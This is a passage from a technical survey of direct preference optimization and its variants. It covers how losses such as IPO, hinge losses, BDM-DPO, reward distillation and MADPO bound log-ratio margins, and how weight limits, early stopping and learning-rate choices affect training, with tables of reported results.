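| Method | No noise | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

(Share of comparisons won.)

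DPO-PRO did best at the highest noise level, but at that level the scores favor the worse response in every pair. The scores all lie between 40% and 60%, a range in which the loss with ρ = 0.1 is lowest at the reference model. So DPO-PRO probably did best because it learned almost nothing from misleading data. At 30% noise, which is closer to the disagreement among real judges, plain DPO did slightly better than every setting of DPO-PRO.

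### Hinge losses

A hinge loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches a chosen value δ, and is zero from there on:

$$\max(0,\ \delta-\beta h).$$

With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, a pair stops contributing to the loss once its gap reaches 10 nats. If updates from other pairs widen the gap further, the loss does not push it back toward 10.

The choice of δ affects training from the start. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Kyunghyun Cho analyzes the version with δ = 0 and points out that a model starting from the reference has almost nothing to learn, because every gap is zero and so is the loss. DPO does not have this problem, though Cho mistakenly thinks it nearly does. At a gap of zero, DPO's logistic loss is 0.69 and its gradient weight is half the maximum.

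Cho also gives the reference model's log-ratio a separate coefficient. If that coefficient is larger than β, training that starts from the reference model initially uses only pairs that the reference already ranks correctly, and widens their gaps. If the coefficient is zero, a pair contributes until the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, regardless of the reference's log-ratio.

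SLiC-HF (2023) also leaves the reference model out of the hinge. The hinge is zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ, so the value of h at which this happens differs from pair to pair. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats, h must reach 20 + δ, while a pair in which it already favors the chosen response by at least δ contributes nothing. SLiC-HF adds a second term that raises the likelihood of a target response, because the hinge alone doesn't keep either response likely.

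### A ceiling that depends on uncertainty

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO, or BDM-DPO, as a remedy for the confident errors they had measured in *The Alignment Paradox*. It leaves the logistic loss unchanged up to a ceiling and makes it flat above:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta h,\,M)\big), \qquad M = M_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\kappa\,\frac{H}{\log |V|}\Big).$$

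H is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token of its answer, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so H/log|V| runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a uniform guess. With the main text's values of M₀ = 3.8 and κ = 1, the ceiling falls from 3.8 when the reference model is certain to 1.4 when it is maximally uncertain. At β = 0.1, these ceilings allow gaps of 38 and 14 nats. The aim is for training to separate two responses less when the reference model is uncertain of the answer.

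The ten-epoch test used the same Mistral-7B model and 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs as the run in which standard DPO's confident errors rose by almost half.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confident errors | Compared with standard DPO | Top-two gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,591 | −2.4% | 3.60 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 47.5% | 1,612 | −14.7% | 3.71 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 47.5% | 1,610 | −21.3% | 3.74 | 0.298 |
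| 8 | 47.6% | 1,559 | −35.3% | 3.78 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 1,480 | −30.7% | 3.77 | 0.363 |

The ceiling clearly prevented the damage from long training, but it helped much less in a run of ordinary length. Most of the 35.3% advantage at epoch 8 comes from the deterioration of standard DPO, since the capped model's own count fell by only 32 after the first epoch. After one epoch, standard DPO made 1,630 confident errors, only 5% more than the capped model made at epoch 8.

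Other one-epoch runs gave similar results. BDM-DPO made 5.3% fewer confident errors than DPO when training started from a Mistral model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and 10.8% fewer (91 versus 102) from a comparable Llama model. On Qwen3-8B, where DPO had caused no runaway growth, BDM-DPO made 3.4% more.

According to the table, calibration error still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. That rise is hard to reconcile with steady accuracy and fewer confident errors. Three other tables in the paper give the capped model's calibration error after one epoch as about 0.36. If that figure is right, calibration hardly changed over ten epochs, which would fit the almost constant top-two gap.

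Making the ceiling depend on entropy seems to contribute little, and a simpler fixed ceiling would probably have done as well. Mistral's average first-token entropy on the test questions was 0.91 nats before this training, less than a tenth of the maximum for its vocabulary, so the ceiling for a prompt with that entropy is 3.5 instead of 3.8. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model trained with standard DPO made 153 confident errors, and the one trained with a fixed ceiling made 142. Models trained with nine settings of the entropy-dependent ceiling made between 138 and 143, and the untrained model made 140.

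The loss caps βh on the training pairs. Huang and colleagues describe the method as capping the top-two gap at 3.80, which is close to M₀, but the top-two gap is a different quantity, measured on test questions. It was already 3.61 before training, and in the pilot with M₀ = 2.0 it was still about 3.3, well above the ceiling.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about the mechanism. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.20, which changes the permitted gap h by a factor of four because the ceiling is on βh. But the capped models made almost the same number of confident errors (1,599, 1,591 and 1,593). So factual confidence may depend less on how wide the log-ratio gaps on training pairs are than on when those pairs stop producing gradients.

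BDM-DPO also made the remaining errors easier to detect. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, using the final layer's entropy to distinguish wrong answers from right ones scored 0.78 after BDM-DPO, compared with 0.62 after standard DPO and 0.69 before training (0.5 is chance). After ten epochs, the BDM-DPO model scored 62.7% on MMLU and the standard DPO model scored 61.8%. The main comparisons don't measure whether people would prefer the BDM-DPO model's responses, so they can't show how much the cap reduces DPO's intended effect.

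### Different targets for different pairs

IPO and label smoothing give every pair the same target. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticizes IPO for this because the target does not adapt to how strong each preference is. In Bradley-Terry terms, IPO's margin of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response. When each pair has a single vote, the model is trained toward that 62% whether judges would split 55 to 45 or 99 to 1, so it overstates the first preference and understates the second.

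The objection holds for a pair that the model can treat separately from all others. But when many similar pairs share weights, their votes average out. If a model can't tell such pairs apart and 55% of the votes go one way, IPO at τ = 0.1 gives them a gap of only 0.5 nats. Clear pairs are still limited to 5 nats, but Azar and colleagues intended that limit, because their objective rewards the probability of winning rather than its log-odds.

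Fisch and colleagues found that a constant target also has a less defensible consequence, which is that extra evidence for a preference can lower confidence in it when it should raise it. Suppose the data rank B above A and C above B. At τ = 0.1, IPO puts each neighboring pair 5 nats apart, so C is 10 nats above A. Adding a vote for C over A reduces that distance to 6.7 nats, because the new pair's target is also 5. Label smoothing has a milder form of the same flaw. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the added vote reduces the distance from 44 nats to 33.

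Fisch and colleagues take each pair's target from a separate reward model instead. Their method, reward distillation, minimizes

$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta h\big)^2,$$

where h now compares y₁ with y₂. The minimum lies at h = (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β, so a reward difference of 2 gives 20 nats at β = 0.1. Close pairs get small targets and clear pairs large ones, and the target is negative if the reward model thinks the recorded vote was wrong. The pairs need no labels of their own. If they cover all possible responses and the rewards are finite, the minimum is the exact RLHF optimum. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response has a reward of 1 and every rejected one a reward of 0, with τ equal to half of β.

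The targets are only as good as the reward model. As in RLHF, they stay finite because developers freeze the reward model before they train the language model.

To test the method, Fisch and colleagues relabelled the TL;DR summaries using a reward model as ground truth, then selected 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. All the distilled models beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time. This condition was harder because the ground-truth model tended to score longer summaries higher. The best method in this condition used distillation from five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. Building those subsets requires knowing the bias in advance, and an ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results.

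Finite margins alone do not explain the improvement. IPO and a variant of DPO with a forward-KL penalty, which Fisch and colleagues also tested, have finite margins too, but neither matched distillation under that condition. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, distillation from a single reward model won 48.2% of comparisons with DPO and lost the same share. Distillation from an ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%.

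Rho's answer to the uniform target, margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO), also starts with a reward model but keeps the recorded votes. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the reward difference r between the chosen and rejected responses. For close pairs, the weight is

$$\frac{\sigma(c\,r)}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad c>1,$$

and for clear pairs c is below 1. Rho proves that the best margin is c times r. With r = 1 and c = 4, the implied preference rises from 73% to 98%. MADPO thus overstates close preferences even more than IPO does, on the theory that they carry the most information.

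The proof averages over both possible labels, as though each pair had many votes. With one vote per pair, the loss is a logistic loss times a positive number, so its minimum is still at an infinite margin. The weights also matter less as margins grow, because multiplying a loss close to $e^{-m}$ by w is the same as shifting the margin m by log w. For clear pairs, the formula is wrong even when the loss is averaged over both labels, because MADPO gives votes that strongly contradict the reward model a weight of 1 to keep training stable. With r = 5 and c = 0.2, Rho's expression for the average loss has its minimum at a margin of 4.7 instead of 1. However small c is, the dampening lowers the target by at most log 2, or 0.69.

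MADPO still did well in practice. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 97,712 TL;DR pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the summaries at five sampling temperatures.

| Opponent | MADPO's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 points |
| DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 points |
| β-DPO | +2.2 to +11.3 points |

β-DPO, a method from 2024, raises β for batches of pairs whose average gap is already wide. Rho notes that its formula can make β negative when the average gap is very small, which would reverse the direction of training.

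Nearly all of MADPO's gain came from the close pairs. A version that changed only the weights of close pairs beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points. Changing only the weights of clear pairs gave a lead of 48 to 52 points, and plain DPO gave 42 to 45. This may be because MADPO nearly ignores votes on close pairs that disagree with the reward model. For r = 1 and c = 4, such a vote has a weight of 0.07, compared with 1.34 for a vote that agrees. If so, MADPO works more by cleaning labels than by limiting margins.

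IPO's poor result shows that a method that pushes harder on selected pairs can do far better than one with a finite target over one epoch, before margins have had much time to grow too large. Rho cautions that the experiment covers only one family of models and one summarization task.

### Stopping points compared

The table gives the gap at which each loss stops falling for a pair with one vote or one soft score, using 0.1 for β or τ.

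| Objective | Stopping point for h | Example | Pull back beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | ∞ | No |
| IPO | 1/(2τ) | 5 nats | Yes |
| Label smoothing | log((1−ε)/ε)/β | 22 nats at ε = 0.1 | Weak |
| Robust DPO | None | ∞ | No |
| DPO-PRO | Log-odds of the lowered score, divided by β | 14 nats at q = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 | Weak |
| Hinge loss | δ/β | 10 nats at δ = 1 | No |
| SLiC-HF | δ minus the reference model's log-odds for the chosen response | 1 nat at δ = 1 if the reference is indifferent | No |
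| Reward distillation | Reward difference divided by β | 20 nats at a difference of 2 | Yes |
| BDM-DPO | M/β | 14 to 38 nats | No |
| MADPO | None | ∞ | No |

Only IPO and SLiC-HF have examples with target margins below 10 nats. Label smoothing, reward distillation and BDM-DPO all allow gaps at which one response is millions of times as likely as the other. The gaps are this large because these methods divide an ordinary margin by a small β, so a developer who wants moderate odds also has to raise β.

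### When both responses become rare

Fisch and colleagues found degenerate optima for DPO, and similar optima exist when the gap is finite. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a probability of 0.10. If a trained model gives the chosen one 10⁻⁶ and the rejected one 7 × 10⁻⁹, the gap is 5 nats and IPO's loss at τ = 0.1 is zero.

In practice, a smaller gap probably limits the damage. In the earlier example of entangled gradients, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by one nat for every three nats the gap grew. If the gradients kept those proportions, the chosen response would become about 5 times less likely at a gap of 5 nats, and about 5 million times less likely at a gap of 46 nats.

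A more direct remedy is to reward the chosen response's likelihood. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, analyze two such methods. The simpler one, DPO+NLL, adds the negative log-likelihood used in supervised fine-tuning:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)-\alpha\log\pi(y_w|x).$$

The push on the chosen response then has a strength of βσ(−βh) + α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term contributes 20 times as much as the DPO term at the start of training, and its share grows as the gap widens. Cho and colleagues conclude that a small α does not fix DPO's problem, while a large one turns the method into supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and draws the model away from the reference.

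In the earlier example, the disentanglement band was the range in which the push on the chosen response is between 1.6 and 2.5 times as strong as the push against the rejected one. With α = 1, this ratio starts at 21, so both responses become more likely. With α = 0.05, it starts at 2, inside the band, but leaves the band once the gap reaches 7 nats, because the DPO push fades and the likelihood push does not. No constant α keeps the ratio inside the band as the gap grows.

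The other method, DPO-Positive or DPOP, applies a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h-\lambda\beta\,\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}\Big)\Big).$$

Cho and colleagues object that the model can still reduce this loss by making the rejected response rarer. With λ = 5, a fall of 30 nats in the rejected response offsets a fall of 5 nats in the chosen one. This objection holds at the optimum, but training may not reach it. When the chosen response is below its reference probability, the loss pushes it up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response down. In the example with the band, any λ above 0.6 makes the chosen response recover. DPOP can therefore keep the chosen response from falling far below its reference probability, but above that probability it is ordinary DPO.

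Neither method makes the gap finite, because the rejected response's probability can still approach zero.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its trained and reference probabilities. The mixture can't fall below a fixed share of the reference probability, so making the rejected response rarer soon stops reducing the loss. After that, the loss can fall only if the chosen response becomes more likely. For a single pair, they prove that if the mixture weights the two probabilities equally and every step reduces the loss, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability. But the optimum still gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected one a probability of 0, so the log-ratio gap is unbounded.

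## Limits on weights, steps and learning rate

IPO and its relatives change the loss, but a developer can also keep the logistic loss and limit how far training moves the weights. In the linearized model of DPO, the margin of pair i is Φᵢ·Δθ, where Φᵢ is the pair's gradient feature and Δθ is the change in the weights since the start of training. Every margin therefore stays finite if Δθ does.

### A cap or a penalty on the weight change

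If the length of Δθ is capped at B, the smallest margin cannot exceed Bγ, where γ is the smallest margin that a change of length one produces along the maximum-margin direction. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, γ is 0.45, so a cap of 5 keeps the smallest margin at or below 2.2. The cap puts the same limit on the log-ratio gap h at every β, because the margin and the gradient feature both contain a factor of β, which cancels. A finite target margin, by contrast, allows wider gaps when β is small.

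A squared penalty, (λ/2)‖Δθ‖², has a similar effect. The preference loss is never negative and the penalty grows without limit, so for any positive λ the total is smallest at a finite Δθ. The following calculation, which comes from no published experiment, gives the size of the margin for a single pair whose gradient feature has length one. The total loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m², and its minimum lies where

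$$\sigma(-m) = \lambda m.$$

The margin m is 3.4 at λ = 0.01 and 7.2 at λ = 0.0001. At β = 0.1, these margins correspond to gaps of 34 and 72 nats, so a weak penalty keeps the gap finite but large.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that as the strength λ of a squared penalty on a linear model's weights goes to zero on separable data, the weights grow without limit and their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. The cause is again the tail of the logistic loss. If the penalty is instead on the sum of the absolute weights, the limit maximizes the smallest margin relative to that sum. The penalty therefore determines the limiting direction, in place of the optimizer's implicit bias. With the squared penalty, the training objective of a linear model has only one minimum, so any optimizer that reaches it finds the same weights.

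This result does not hold for every nonlinear model. *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019) gives an example in which the output grows only with the logarithm of the weights' length. An exponential loss then falls like one over the length, which is too slow for the smallest margins to dominate the loss. As a result, the solutions need not approach the maximum margin as the cap on the length grows.

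The maximum-margin solution is not necessarily the best one. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* argues for choosing λ carefully, because the value with the lowest test error can lie at either end of the range or anywhere between. Rosset and colleagues also expected penalized models to predict better in general, though they had often seen maximum-margin models do well.

### Early stopping

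Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights after training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) with the penalized solution at penalty strength λ = 1/t. For any smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.59 and 3.4 times as long as the penalized one.

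The agreement is much closer in the example with 99 correct pairs and one mislabelled pair.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy, length | Length ÷ accuracy | Time t = 1/λ | Accuracy, length | Length ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2, 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 4.1, 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 4.6, 4.7 | 1.0 | 10 | 5.5, 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 6.5, 8.8 | 1.4 | 100 | 8.0, 11.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10.5, 16.9 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 12.7, 21.2 | 1.7 |

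(Weights that minimize the sum of the 100 losses plus the penalty, and weights after gradient flow without a penalty.)

The directions differ by less than 4 degrees in every row, and the weight vector from early stopping is about a quarter to a third longer. At λ = 1 or t = 1, the weight on length is less than a third of the weight on accuracy, so the model still ranks the mislabelled pair in its true order, which it did not do with a finite target margin in this example. Fitting the wrong label would require a longer weight vector than the penalty or the training time allows.

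Wu and colleagues also prove that early stopping can make predicted probabilities accurate. They assume Gaussian features, noisy labels that follow a logistic model, and more weights than examples, so the training data are separable although the population is not. As the data grow, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time recovers the true label probabilities. If training continues forever, the loss on new examples goes to infinity and the error in the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant. For a broad class of these problems, any model that fits every training label needs exponentially more data than the early-stopped model to predict new labels with near-optimal accuracy.

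Single votes from judges who disagree resemble these noisy labels, so the theorem supports keeping preference training short. But the stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. The theorem also concerns preference probabilities, σ(βh), which are a poor measure of confidence in facts.

### The learning rate as a budget for movement

A lemma used by Wu and colleagues implies that, under plain gradient descent, the weights can move at most √(1.39t) in training time t when the average loss starts at 0.69. Quadrupling the training time therefore doubles this limit.

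Adam needs a different calculation because it divides out the size of the gradient. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, bound the average size of its steps. A single step can be larger than the learning rate, but over a long run a weight moves by at most roughly the sum of the learning rates, unless its gradients change enormously in size. Gronich and Vardi also use the summed learning rate to measure how far Adam could move. If that sum is finite, so is the total movement, however many steps follow.

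The sum of the learning rates over all steps is small in preference training. The main runs in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) lasted about 2,031 steps. The learning rate rose linearly for the first tenth of each run and then fell linearly, so its average was half its peak. With a peak of 10⁻⁶, the sum is about 0.001.

Small changes to individual weights add up across a model with billions of them. If each of 4 billion weights moved consistently in one direction for a total change of 0.001, Δθ would have a Euclidean length of about 63. Actual movement is shorter because gradients from different batches partly cancel. The budget limits how far the weights can move, but converting it into a margin requires knowing the gradient features.

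### Weight decay toward zero

Most developers use AdamW, a version of Adam with a weight decay setting, λ. At each step, it multiplies every weight by (1 − λ × learning rate). This decay differs from the squared penalty on Δθ in two ways.

First, AdamW pulls the weights toward zero, whereas the penalty pulls them toward their starting values, which in fine-tuning hold everything the model has already learned. The penalty has no effect until training moves the weights, but decay toward zero erodes that learning even where the preference data give no reason to change it.

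Second, Adam normalizes the gradient but AdamW does not normalize the decay. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges on full batches, under mild conditions on its settings, the result satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. For a convex loss, it is the best solution within those limits. In the example with a single pair, starting from zero, λ = 0.01 therefore gives a margin of 100, compared with 3.4 under the squared penalty. As the pair's gradient shrinks, Adam's steps keep their size and continue to outweigh the decay. (The usual constant of 10⁻⁸ in Adam's denominator would stop the margin near 20.)

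Preference training moves weights far too little to reach these limits. Xie and Li trained a two-layer transformer for 12,800 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.0032, so the learning rates summed to about 40 over the run. The largest weight approached 1/λ under three settings of Adam's averaging factors but exceeded it under the default setting. In a DPO run where the learning rates sum to 0.001, decay with λ = 0.1 shrinks a weight by only 0.01%, which has almost no effect on the margins.

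### Why the length of the weights can mislead

Large weights in a transformer do not necessarily produce confident predictions, because normalization layers rescale their inputs to a standard size. In a common design, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and a normalization layer rescales this sum before it passes to the next layer or the output matrix. If the model has no bias terms and its output matrix is separate from the embeddings, doubling the embeddings and every matrix that adds to the sum would double the sum, but normalization would cancel the factor and leave the model's probabilities unchanged. By contrast, doubling only the few thousand scale factors in the last normalization layer would double every logit.

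A limit on the total length of the weight vector treats these changes alike. When a normalization layer cancels the scale of some weights, only their direction matters, and Xie and Li note that weight decay then changes the effective learning rate. If such weights are half as long, a step of the same size turns them through about twice the angle, so weight decay can make the model's behavior change faster. The distance from the starting weights is a better measure for short runs because the linearized model relates it to the margins, but this relation weakens as the weights move further.

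### Low-rank adapters and rotations

Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each chosen matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable weights, 0.8% of the number in the full matrix.

LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far. If the adapters can rank every pair correctly, and scaling up their weights widens every margin, then no finite weights minimize the DPO loss. For 100,000 training pairs, Cover's threshold for separating random labels with a linear model is 50,000 weights, and even a single adapter can have more than twice that many. LoRA can still slow the growth of margins, because the best direction available to the adapters may separate the pairs less well than the best direction overall.

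*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing weight limits in DPO. Its method, RoPO, rotates the columns of each weight matrix together, which preserves the angles between them, and trains a separate length for each column. RoPO was motivated by measurements showing that DPO made the directions of these columns more crowded in the layers examined, especially at small β, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) spread them out.

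| Method | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Llama-2-13B: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5 | 5.4 | 12.8 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| DPO | 9.7 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
| RoPO | 11.4 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 22.4 |

(Win rates in percent, adjusted for the length of the answers.)

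RoPO beat DPO on every benchmark, and Yang and colleagues report that it suppressed rejected responses less. LoRA did worse than ordinary DPO in five of the six comparisons, so restricting the weights does not help by itself. The results do not isolate the effect of limiting column lengths, because RoPO sets no upper limit on them and trains only 0.015% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

No published experiment appears to cap or penalize the distance from the starting weights in DPO and report the resulting margins. The evidence for such limits is exact for linear models but indirect for language models.

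### Open training recipes

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 use short training and low learning rates. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one epoch of DPO for each of three models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used two epochs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes tests for SmolLM3 that started from a baseline of one epoch and mostly used a DPO variant called APO-zero.

| Recipe | Epochs | Peak learning rate | β |
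|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5, per token |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5, per token |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5, per token |
| SmolLM3 | 1 (baseline) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 did best in tests |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, main runs | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 to 0.08 |

Olmo 3's β of 5 looks large only because its loss divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For two 500-token responses, it is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.01, so their total log-ratios must differ by 460 nats to reach a margin of 4.6.

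*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses the recipe for the 7B Instruct model, with AdamW and a linearly decaying learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* both set weight decay to zero. No published DPO test seems to vary weight decay.

Tests of the other settings show that a short run can still go too far. Mahadik and colleagues varied the learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models. For the 4B model, the best setting would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst settings made it perform worse than its SFT checkpoint. This model did best on chat benchmarks at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and on tests of knowledge and reasoning at 2 × 10⁻⁶. When UltraFeedback replaced the main dataset, the best learning rate was the highest tested, 4 × 10⁻⁶. These runs had only 469 steps,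 so a higher rate might have made up for the shorter training, but the change of data could also explain the result.

Hugging Face tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ for SmolLM3. Rates about ten times lower than in SFT improved the model, and higher ones harmed its extended reasoning. Values of β below 0.1 made it worse than the SFT checkpoint. Hugging Face's playbook says that a lower β keeps the model closer to the reference, but in DPO a lower β lets it move further away. The result therefore fits the other evidence that a low β lets training move the model too far.

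The best β varies between setups. In *GAW-PO* (2026), ordinary DPO did best near β = 0.02, and its performance fell sharply at lower values. Mahadik and colleagues, however, found the best overall scores at 0.01, the lowest value they tried, for every model size on their main dataset. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences between settings on a narrow task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

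### How far real runs get

In a single epoch, each pair is new to the model, so each gradient is, on average, the gradient of the loss over all the pairs and votes that the same process could have produced. Where judges disagree, the margins that minimize this wider loss are finite. In a second epoch, the model starts to fit the random variation in individual votes.

This protection depends on disagreement in the labels. For SmolLM3's reasoning data, Hugging Face marked responses from Qwen3-32B as chosen and those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. Labels assigned this way never conflict, even on new pairs. If a model can reliably tell the two sources apart, wider margins keep reducing the loss even on fresh data, and only the limits on training stop the margins from growing.

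Most one-epoch runs probably end before the support pairs dominate the gradient. In Sasaki and Sato's measurements, the top tenth of pairs accounted for only about 11% of the accumulated gradient weight after one epoch, barely more than an equal share. But individual margins can already be extreme by then. In the Mistral-7B experiments on overconfidence, the largest margin after one epoch on UltraFeedback was 36.7.

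A model's quality can also collapse during a training run of ordinary length. *GroupDPO* (2026) trains an Olmo 3 7B model with a variant of DPO that uses groups of eight responses, and compares checkpoints by their average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| β | Weight of added likelihood term | Earlier checkpoint | Step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 38.2 (step 200) | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
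| 5 | 1 | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | 1 | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

The model's mathematics score fell to zero between steps 200 and 1,139 when the likelihood term was left out. The decline was much smaller with the term, especially at high β. The earlier checkpoints may have been chosen for their high scores, which would exaggerate the smaller declines but cannot explain a fall to zero. *Olmo 3* reports a milder version of the same pattern, in which performance rises to a task-dependent optimum and then falls.

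Finding that optimum requires testing what the model can do. Mahadik and colleagues found that the DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the best settings. Its rank correlation with benchmark performance was between 0.10 and 0.18, and for the smallest model, choosing settings by this loss led to the worst one on the chat benchmarks. Benchmark scores partway through training were more useful. After 600 steps, about 30% of the run, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model's size.
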